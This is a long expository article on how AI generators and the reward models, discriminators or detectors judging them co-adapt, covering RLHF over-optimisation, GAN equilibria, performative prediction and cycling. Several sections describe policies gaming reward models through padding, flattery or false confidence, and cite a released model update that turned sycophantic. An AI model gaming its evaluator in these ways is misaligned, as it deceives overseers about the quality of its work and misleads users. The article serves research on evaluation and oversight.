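# Co-adaptation between AI generators and the AI evaluators or detectors they face

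## What changes when the evaluator learns too

Many AI systems learn from, or have to get past, a second AI system. The first is a generator, which produces items such as answers, images or emails, and the second is an evaluator, a learned system that scores or classifies them. A company training a chatbot uses an evaluator to tell good answers from bad ones. A university may use one to guess whether a person or a machine wrote an essay, and email providers use them to catch spam. The generator, or whoever runs it, benefits from more favorable verdicts, and the evaluator's owners have reason to update it when its verdicts are wrong. The two systems co-adapt when each keeps being adjusted in response to the other.

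The evaluator's owners care about validity, which is how well its verdicts track what they want to measure on the generator's current outputs. An evaluator can have good validity in January and poor validity in June even if it stays the same, because the generator's outputs have changed.

### A frozen evaluator

The simplest case is an evaluator that nobody updates, and the best-studied example is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, so that it gives any answer a single number. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in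 the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the usual objective, which the policy π should make as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y the policy's answer, r the reward model's score and π_ref the starting model, as it was before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. It is computed by dividing the probability the policy gives each answer it writes by the probability the starting model gave that answer, then averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers. The distance is zero at the start and grows as the policy drifts towards answers the starting model would rarely have written. β sets how heavily training penalizes this drift.

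But r only stands in for what people want. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online RLHF textbook, Lambert credits it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

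Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quantified Goodhart's law for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxy alone and scored the results with both models. They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

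The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, peaked and then fell, and this last stage is over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL distance, the gold score R followed two simple formulas:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how much real quality the optimisation adds, and β is how fast the proxy goes wrong (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results at 60,000.

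Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxy hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same KL distance. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, though this result may depend on the training settings. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert still calls the penalty the main control in practice. The two views are compatible, since the penalty can usefully limit how far the policy moves even if it does not improve the score at a given distance.

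Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores higher on the proxy for new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can go wrong, three of which need only a frozen measure. In "regressional" Goodhart, the score is quality plus noise, so the top-scoring answers owe part of their score to noise. Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved noise makes the gains in quality smaller than expected from the scores but never reverses them. To explain why quality falls instead of levelling off, they point mostly to "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no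 longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy ends up writing answers longer than any a rater ever saw, where extra length has stopped helping. "Causal" Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality but doesn't cause it, so producing more of that feature doesn't improve quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the severity of the problem depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. When very large gaps are not too rare, optimising the measure can harm the goal instead of merely being useless.

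More data allows further optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the policy may travel. A policy that travels much beyond log M risks over-optimisation. Taken literally, the formula implies that where log M is the smaller term, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

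The curve still appears with better models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing on a reward model alone. The reward model's score rose continuously, while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. The problem has also appeared in a public release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything a user told it, and withdrew the update three days later. By Lambert's account, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the others in training. The offline benchmarks looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

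### When the measured party reacts

In all of the above, the optimiser works against a fixed measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's fourth mechanism, "adversarial" Goodhart, adds another agent that has its own goals and reacts to the measure. Their stock example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this effect, because they thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak to manipulate a reward model. They warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger models.

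Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the idea to several systems acting on one another, and points to a related problem for anyone who plans to retrain an evaluator. Sometimes a system helps produce the data that its owners use to check it. For example, if a model predicts more crime in one district, the police send more patrols there, the patrols find more crime, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

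### Three kinds of loop

When the evaluator also updates, the method it uses makes a large difference, mainly because that method determines who holds the data and who controls the pace.

In joint training, a single program updates both sides in the same run, often a few steps at a time. The classic example is a generative adversarial network, which trains an image generator against a discriminator that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. *Cooper* (2025) similarly trains a policy and a reward model together, and reports better results than with a fixed reward model, though its updates still rely on an external language model. Because one team controls both sides, it can slow down either one, save every version, or start again.

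Retraining between rounds is slower. Developers freeze the reward model, train a policy against it, collect new labels on the policy's outputs, use them to train a new reward model, and repeat. Everything in the previous pages about frozen evaluators applies within each round. Wang and colleagues also count less formal repairs as part of this cycle, such as rewriting the rules an AI judge applies or adding adversarial examples.

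In an open contest, the generator and the evaluator have separate owners who share no data. A spammer has to write messages without seeing the email provider's filter, and the provider does not get next month's messages in advance. Each side learns from results, such as which messages got through and which ones users reported. Labels arrive late or never, and neither side can make the other delay its next change.

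### Judging origin and judging quality

Evaluators also differ in what they judge, which affects what happens when the generator succeeds. A detector judges whether a person or a machine wrote something. If the generator's outputs follow the same distribution as human writing, no detector can do better than chance. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a similar problem in a method that trains an agent to copy expert demonstrations until a discriminator cannot tell the two apart. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every situation and action, so nobody can use it afterwards to judge which action is better.

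A reward model scores quality, so its success does not inherently conflict with the policy's. In principle, a policy can write excellent answers and the reward model can still rank them correctly, though ranking may get harder as the differences between answers shrink.

"Convergence" means different things for different evaluators. A discriminator has converged when its accuracy is 50%, which is what the builder of an image generator wants but a serious problem for a newsroom trying to screen fakes. A reward model has converged well when the policy stops changing and the scores still match people's judgments. The figures can also stop changing because the policy and evaluator have settled on the same mistake, and Wang and colleagues think co-adaptation often ends with such shared blind spots.

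### Settling, cycling and erosion

Three outcomes are possible. Both sides may settle and stop changing, they may cycle back to strategies they had dropped, or the evaluator may erode, becoming less valid each round. To see the difference, suppose a team saves three versions of a quality evaluator and three of the generator, with evaluator 2 retrained on generator 2's answers, and so on. Each cell in this invented table gives the percentage of answer pairs on which the evaluator picks the same winner as a fresh panel of careful readers. A coin toss would score 50.

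| Outcome | Evaluator | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | Version 1 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| | Version 2 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| | Version 3 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Cycling | Version 1 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| | Version 2 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| | Version 3 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Erosion | Version 1 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| | Version 2 | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| | Version 3 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

In the settling case, nothing changes after round two, so versions 2 and 3 match. In the cycling case, evaluator 2 catches generator 2's new trick but no longer catches the old one. Generator 3 then goes back to the old trick, and evaluator 3 is the same as evaluator 1. In the erosion case, the evaluator does worse against each new generator, and evaluator 3 is worse than evaluator 1 even on the oldest answers.

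Most teams watch only the score against the current opponent, which is the diagonal of each block. That diagonal is 70, 70, 70 for both settling and cycling. For erosion it falls to 60 and then 50, but only because a fresh panel supplied the verdicts. If the team checks its evaluator against labels from inside the loop, such as an earlier version's verdicts or the choices of raters misled by the same answers, the score may stay at 70 there too. With a detector of origin, a fall to 50 could equally mean that the system has settled with a successful generator.

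Researchers who simulate evolution met this problem long ago. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of success against contemporary opponents "effectively meaningless" because the opponents change too. They examine a remedy from the 1990s, which pits each generation's champion against the opponent's earlier champions and shades the results in a grid. Steady progress should appear as a smooth gradient and regular cycling as diagonal bands. Of 22 such grids in the literature, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, ten showed an irregular tartan pattern, and none showed regular bands. In simulated games of rock–paper–scissors, Cartlidge and Bullock found that irregular cycling and random drift can both produce the tartan pattern, so even a full grid may not show which one occurred.

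Testing generators against discriminators from throughout training is still far better than pairing only versions from the same point in training. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) tested 20 saved generators of house-number images against 20 saved discriminators from the same training run. A generator's average success against all the discriminators tracked a separate measure of image quality. When they left out matches between versions far apart in training, that average stopped being informative, although a rating system borrowed from chess could still recover the generators' order. On a toy problem that the generator had mastered, later discriminators gave no useful judgments even on the generator's early, poor attempts, but discriminators that had trained against ten past generators could still judge them.

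Researchers disagree about which outcome to expect. Some expect both sides to settle at a point where neither can gain by changing alone. Others expect them to cycle, because each repair to the evaluator reopens a weakness that an earlier version had closed. A third view is that the evaluator's validity erodes, and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how this could happen. Because the policy's outputs shape the next reward model, optimisation can favour outputs that lead that model to overrate them. A fourth view is that the outcome depends not only on the learning dynamics but also on the resources each side needs to adapt and on how much outside evidence, such as new human labels or signed records of origin, reaches the evaluator.

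## The case that both sides settle

Two theorems, one about joint training and one about retraining between rounds, support the view that both sides settle. Each describes a point at which neither side has a reason to change, and gives conditions under which learning reaches it.

### The ideal game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve until nobody can tell fake money from real. The generator G turns random noise into items such as images. The discriminator D sees real and generated items and gives each item x a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is real. The two sides compete over a single quantity:

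V = average over real items of log D(x) + average over generated items of log(1 − D(x))

Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it.

To find where this leads, start with the best discriminator against a given generator. An item x occurs with probability p_data(x) among real items and p_gen(x) among generated ones, so it adds p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best answer:

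D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Now put this answer back into V, to see what loss remains for the generator. Let m be the even mixture of the two distributions, (p_data + p_gen)/2. The denominator above is then 2m, so each of the two averages contributes a −log 2, and what is left over is the KL distance from each distribution to m:

loss = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_gen ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD

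JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of those two KL distances. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The generator's lowest possible loss is therefore −log 4, about −1.386, which it reaches only by reproducing the data distribution exactly. D*(x) is then 1/2 for every item.

For example, suppose the real images are 80% cats and 20% dogs. The generator draws both animals perfectly but produces only 40% cats.

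| Image | Share of real images | Share of generated images | Discriminator's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, before equilibrium | 80% | 40% | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67 |
| Dog, before equilibrium | 20% | 60% | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 |
| Cat, at equilibrium | 80% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Dog, at equilibrium | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |

Before equilibrium, a discriminator that calls every cat real and every dog fake is right 70% of the time on an even mix of real and generated images. The generator's loss is −1.214, and it can lower this by generating more cats, because the discriminator scores them higher. Once 80% of its images are cats, both animals score the same and the discriminator does no better than chance. Neither side can then gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

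Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that learning reaches this point under three conditions. Both networks need enough capacity, the discriminator has to reach its best answer at every step, and each update has to change the generator's distribution directly, by a small amount. The loss is then convex in that distribution, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. It adjusts the weights of a network, and the loss is not convex in the weights. Goodfellow accepts in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the result does not apply to deep networks. Training the discriminator to its optimum every time would also take too much computation, and the 2014 experiments alternated one step for each side.

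That shortcut matters even in a small problem. In *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, Li, Madry and colleagues (2018) had a generator find the centres of two bell curves. They prove that the generator succeeds from essentially any starting point if the discriminator is optimal at every step. With ordinary gradient steps, the generator often failed, for instance by putting both curves in the same place, and it kept failing even when the discriminator took many more steps than the generator. The ideal result is therefore most relevant where the evaluator can be fully re-optimised before the generator changes again.

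### Retraining until nothing changes

An evaluator's owners often can't control the generator, so they deploy a version, see what the generator produces, and retrain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of loop. The paper uses "performative" for predictions that change what they predict, as in Manheim's example of crime forecasts that direct police patrols. Loan applicants may also alter their applications to suit a bank's model, which is closer to a generator facing an evaluator.

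In each round, the owners deploy a model, collect the data that result, and choose the new settings that have the lowest average loss on those data. A model is stable if this procedure returns the same model. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three numbers:

- ε is how strongly the data react. Moving the model's settings by one unit shifts the data by at most ε. (The shift is in "earth mover's distance", the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other.)
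- β is the smoothness of the loss. When the data shift by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.
- γ is the curvature of the loss. When the settings move by one unit, the slope changes by at least γ.

If two models are one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most εβ. Retraining moves each model to the point where the slope of its loss is zero. With curvature γ, a move of εβ/γ is enough to cancel the difference in slopes, so the retrained models are at most εβ/γ apart. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so each round multiplies another model's distance to it by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start.

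Suppose β = γ = 1 and the evaluator starts 8 units from the stable point. If ε = 0.5, the distance falls to at most 4, 2 and 1 over the first three rounds, and to less than 0.01 after ten. If ε = 1.2, the upper limit on the distance grows to 9.6, 11.5 and 13.8, and to nearly 50 after ten rounds. Because this is only an upper limit, a factor above 1 removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that retraining fails. Retraining can fail in very simple cases, though. Suppose an evaluator estimates an average, using the loss ½(y − θ)², and the true average is 1 + εθ because the generators react to the estimate θ. With ε = 0.5, the stable estimate is 2 and each round halves the distance to it, but with ε = 1.2, the stable estimate is −5 and each round increases the distance by 20%.

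Perdomo and colleagues show that such failures exist for every ε of at least γ/β, and when the loss lacks curvature or smoothness. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, confirms that no guarantee remains if any of the assumptions fails. When they all hold, retraining on a finite sample still gets close to the stable point, but the number of examples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features.

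The theorem helps predict which contests should settle. In their credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants change features such as the number of open credit lines, with a penalty proportional to 1/ε. A large ε means features are easy to change, so an evaluator is more likely to settle if it relies on features that are hard to change.

Reactions can also jump, which is a more awkward problem. In another of their examples, every outcome is 1 if the model's setting is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because they arise whenever people act on a threshold, as when a filter blocks everything above a certain score.

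A stable point is also not always the best one, because each round of retraining fits the current data and ignores how the new model will change them. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ. The stable setting is θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the setting with the lowest error is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the stable model predicts 63.3% heads, which matches the true probability. The best model predicts 70%, and the coin then lands heads 65% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.230 against 0.232), because the higher prediction makes the coin more predictable.

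The gap here is tiny, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it stays small if the data react weakly and the loss changes slowly as the data change. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable point is the worst possible setting, by an arbitrarily large margin. In some of these cases, ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, so retraining reliably converges to the worst model. An evaluator's owners therefore can't treat convergence as evidence that the evaluator is good.

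### Discriminators with limited capacity

The 2014 proof assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, found that a discriminator with a limited number of parameters can fail to distinguish a generator's output from real data even when the output covers little of that data.

A generator could memorise a sample of real images and output nothing else. If the sample contains somewhat more than p/δ² images, then almost certainly no discriminator with p parameters can tell this generator from the full range of real images by a margin greater than δ. This is because p parameters allow only a limited number of substantially different discriminators, and every one of them gives almost the same average answer on a sample this large as on the full distribution. Showing the discriminator more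 real images doesn't help, because its capacity limits it. Both sides could then settle with the discriminator answering about 1/2, although most of the real distribution is missing from the generator's output.

How much this matters depends on p and δ. For a discriminator with a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, p/δ² is 100 million images, before constants and logarithmic factors. A generator with that much variety would be good enough for many purposes. The theorem shows that settling doesn't guarantee variety, but it doesn't establish how much variety real generators have. Arora and colleagues mention follow-up experiments that found a lack of variety.

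The same paper also strengthens the case for settling. Whatever the real data look like, a mixture of roughly p/δ² generators, again up to logarithmic factors, can keep every discriminator with p parameters from separating real from generated data by more than a margin of δ. A single network with about p² parameters can imitate the mixture. So an approximate equilibrium exists, in which neither side could gain more than a little by changing. Arora and colleagues tried a small version with five generators and five discriminators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, rose from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single pair with five times the parameters reached only 7.34. The paper leaves open whether ordinary training would find the equilibrium.

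*Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes a second reply from later work. For some pairings of generator and discriminator, a small margin does imply that the two distributions are close in earth mover's distance, if at least one possible generator can reproduce the data exactly. Whether an equilibrium exists can also depend on the generator's ability to match the data.

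### Games without an equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, studied generators that cannot match the data. Suppose the real data form a bell curve centred on zero, and the generator can only produce narrower curves. Its closest match is the widest curve it can make, also centred on zero. The best discriminator against that curve rates values far from zero as probably real. But if that discriminator stays fixed, the generator does better by moving its whole curve to one side, and then a different discriminator becomes the best one. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that several standard versions of the GAN have no equilibrium in this setting. Designers often limit the generator to keep training stable, but such limits don't always rule out an equilibrium. Some versions have one when the real data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

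Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested real networks. They trained three standard GANs on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze each discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000. If training had reached an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss any further. In all six runs, its loss fell rapidly and its images lost their quality completely. Gao and colleagues measured the same over-optimisation with frozen reward models, but here it occurred in systems that appeared to have finished training.

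Farnia and Ozdaglar answer their own objection by arguing that a Nash equilibrium is the wrong thing to look for. It requires each side's choice to be the best against an opponent that doesn't change, but a discriminator normally gets to respond. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side moves first and takes the other's response into account. Farnia and Ozdaglar define a "proximal" equilibrium, in which the discriminator may respond, but only by a limited amount. They prove that one exists for the best generator in Wasserstein GANs, a widely used family. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that a single parameter can move this definition anywhere between Nash and Stackelberg.

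The reply works for joint training, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to keep using the evaluator afterwards. The pair stays settled only while the discriminator can keep adapting to the generator, so its owners can't freeze it and keep training the generator.

### Image and video models since 2024

None of these theorems shows that ordinary training finds an equilibrium where one exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple game in which gradient training circles the equilibrium instead of reaching it. Evidence that both sides settle therefore has to come from training runs.

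Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, set out to show that GANs don't deserve their reputation for instability. Their discriminator compares each generated image with a real one instead of judging it alone, which stops the generator from crowding all its images just past a single boundary. Two penalties, one for real images and one for generated ones, keep the discriminator's answers from changing too sharply as an image changes. On a test with 1,000 distinct types of image, the generator produced all 1,000, against 693 with the same penalties and the older loss. On photographs of faces it reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a well-known earlier GAN. (FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.)

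Huang and colleagues also prove that training with only one of the two penalties converges if it starts near the equilibrium. But when they used only the penalty on real images, training soon diverged, probably because early training is far from the equilibrium. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) proves convergence for a different penalty, but again only near the equilibrium, and in a toy model.

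Researchers have also kept training stable in larger networks. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, found that enlarging the networks often made training diverge. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the network's width fixed this across four sizes, and the largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, stabilised training by encouraging the generator to learn one fixed mapping from noise to images, whereas an ordinary GAN may learn any of many possible mappings. Their deepest model, with 112 layers, reached an FID of 1.94.

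Much recent work uses adversarial training as a late stage for diffusion models, which normally build an image or video from noise in many small steps. *One-Forcing* (2026) traces a series of methods that use a discriminator to cut this to one step or a few. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reached one step with a generator and a discriminator of 8 billion parameters each. Without a penalty on the discriminator, training collapsed and the generator produced plain coloured plates. With the penalty, training worked, and raters preferred the one-step images to the original model's 25-step images for visual fidelity, though not for structure or for matching the prompt. But the team used the image model saved after 350 updates, before its quality began to degrade. The two sides don't need to settle if a team can save the best version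 and stop, but a spam filter's owners can't do that.

Researchers still disagree about how dependable adversarial training is. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) relies on a final adversarial stage with real data to restore quality, while *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) calls adversarial training unstable and proposes an alternative. The disagreement may partly come from differences in what the discriminator evaluates. In *AAD-1* (2026), discriminators that evaluated video frame by frame tended to produce generators that made motionless videos, and evaluating the whole video was more stable. This resembles the problem that Arora and colleagues identified, since a motionless video can pass a check on every frame.

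The choice of reference images also matters. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) compared using real photographs as references with using images from the slower diffusion model that the generator was learning to imitate. With photographs, the discriminator could rely on differences in texture that the generator never removed, and the outputs had pronounced artifacts. With the slower model's images, the generator's loss rose at first and then levelled off, and the outputs were clean. That fits the theory, in which an equilibrium is easiest to secure when the generator can match its target.

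A loss that levels off is still weak evidence of settling. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a one-step image generator against a discriminator that reads image features through a random mixing, which designers usually draw once and keep. Image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly declined. The discriminator's margin between real and generated images stayed high and almost constant, so its scores did not reflect the decline. When the researchers swapped in a fresh mixing, the margin dropped from about 5 to about 0, which means the discriminator had learned to separate the images only through the old mixing. A simple classifier also separated real from generated images more easily through a fresh mixing than through the old one. The generator had apparently corrected the flaws that the old mixing made visible and left others in place. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000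 steps prevented the late decline, and image quality kept improving.

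## The case that both sides cycle

Training may never reach an equilibrium, even when one exists. People who expect cycling point to two causes. Ordinary learning steps can keep both sides circling an equilibrium, even in a game with a single obvious solution. The available strategies may also form a loop, in which each new strategy beats the one before it but loses to an older one.

### Circling a known equilibrium

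Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built about the smallest GAN possible. All the real data sit at 0 on a line, and the generator puts all its output at one point, θ. The discriminator gives an item at position x a suspicion score of ψx. Training adjusts the slope ψ to raise the generated item's score and θ to lower it. At the only equilibrium, θ and ψ are both 0, so the generator matches the data and the discriminator scores every item the same.

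Near that equilibrium, and with the loss scaled to keep the numbers simple, a training step of size h does this:

- new θ = θ − hψ
- new ψ = ψ + hθ

Suppose the generator starts too far to the right, at θ = 1, with ψ = 0. The discriminator learns to treat large values as likely fakes, so ψ rises and the generator moves left. With h = 0.1, the generator reaches the target at 0 after about 16 steps. But ψ is then at its highest, so the generator moves past the target. ψ starts to fall only once θ is negative, and by the time ψ is back to 0, the generator is at least as far left of the target as it started to the right.

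The squares of the two new values add up to (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the pair's distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1, a hundred steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. The pair spirals outward at any nonzero step size, though more slowly when h is smaller. With infinitely small steps, the distance would stay constant and the pair would move in a circle. If the two sides take turns instead of moving at the same moment, they circle at a roughly steady distance, provided the steps are not too large.

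The remedy is to penalise the discriminator for a steep slope. Its update becomes ψ + h(θ − ψ), which pulls ψ back towards 0. Each step then multiplies the distance by about √0.91 on average, so a hundred steps reduce it to about 1% of its starting value.

| Step | θ, no penalty | ψ, no penalty | θ, with penalty | ψ, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
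| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

A more powerful discriminator would not help, because in this game a straight line separates real from generated items as well as any other function. Mescheder and colleagues trace the problem to the slope, which nothing pushes to zero without the penalty. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data will move away if the slope ψ is not 0. They expect the same problem in larger systems when the real data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible items, as photographs do among all possible arrangements of pixels. The discriminator's score can then slope steeply just outside the slice and push the generator off it.

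They also prove that a slope penalty on either real or generated items makes larger GANs converge, if the generator can reproduce the data and training starts close enough to the equilibrium. With a penalty on real images, they trained a single generator on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, while training without it quickly collapsed. Huang and colleagues, however, later needed penalties on both real and generated images.

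### Strategies that form a ring

Cycling can also come from the way strategies beat one another. Cartlidge and Bullock describe two populations that evolve to play rock–paper–scissors against each other. If one population plays paper slightly too often, scissors spreads in the other. The first then shifts towards rock, the second towards paper, and so on. Each change helps against the current opponents, but neither population becomes better than its ancestors. In their simplest simulation, with 20 players on each side, a full cycle took about 40 generations. Stronger selection or more frequent mutation generally made the cycle faster.

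An evaluator can end up in the same position if each repair weakens an older one. Suppose a policy can use padding, flattery or false confidence to get a high score for a poor answer. The reward model's owners have three patches, and each blocks one trick well, a second partly and the third hardly at all. This table gives invented percentages of poor answers that get a high score.

| Policy's trick | Padding patch | Flattery patch | Confidence patch |
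|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Flattery | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| False confidence | 50 | 90 | 10 |

If the policy starts with padding, the owners apply the padding patch. The policy's best reply is then flattery. Once the owners patch flattery, false confidence becomes the best trick. The confidence patch lets padding work again, and the cycle repeats. In the game's equilibrium, both sides randomise. If the owners picked a patch at random for each answer, every trick would work half the time and the policy would gain nothing by switching.

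Whether the ring can be removed depends largely on why the patches interfere with each other. The reward model may have forgotten the older tricks because its owners retrained it only on the latest one. In that case a broader training set could teach it all three patches at once, every cell would fall to 10, and the ring would disappear. But the patches may also conflict. A model that marks down every long answer will also mark down thorough ones, and correcting that may let padding back in. With such a conflict, the best available result may be a compromise such as the random mix, even with a broader training set.

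Biologists use the term "Red Queen dynamics" for contests in which both sides have to keep adapting. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen found that the species in a given group die out at a constant rate, although one might expect them to get better at surviving. He proposed that one species' improvement makes life harder for the others, so each must keep adapting just to hold its place, like the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*. These dynamics don't have to be cyclical, since both sides could be improving at the same speed. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) recounts four possible outcomes that the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs listed in 1979: one side dies out, one side reaches its optimum at the other's expense, both reach a local optimum, or they cycle forever.

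Simione and Nolfi (2019) report that endless cycling is the most common result when researchers evolve competing populations on a computer. Their claim may be too strong, because none of the published grids that Cartlidge and Bullock collected clearly showed cycling.

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller devised the test those grids use in 1995, for simulated pursuers and evaders. In the invented ring above, testing the current reward model against stored older policies would reveal the cycle immediately. The third version of the reward model, which has the confidence patch, gives a high score to 10% of the current policy's poor answers, 50% of the previous policy's and 90% of the first policy's.

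An evaluator that does well against every opponent in its own history may still do badly against others. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* therefore recommends also testing players against opponents from separate runs, which they have never faced.

### Memory as a remedy

Besides slope penalties, most remedies for cycling rely on some kind of memory, and the simplest is averaging. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, kept a running average of the generator's weights during training. The average of all the points on a circle is its centre, so in a simple circling game a uniform average converges to the equilibrium even though the players keep circling. An average that discounts older versions never reaches the equilibrium, but it traces a much smaller circle. With a discount factor of 0.999, the radius shrinks from 1 to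 0.001.

On real networks the discounted average usually worked better, probably because a generator's early versions are too different from its later ones to be worth including. Yazıcı and colleagues found that averaging also improved generators they had trained with a slope penalty, and they take this as a sign that penalised training still cycles in practice.

Averaging produces a better generator without ending the cycle, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants to use the evaluator. In the one-parameter game, the average discriminator has a slope of zero, so it gives every item the same score.

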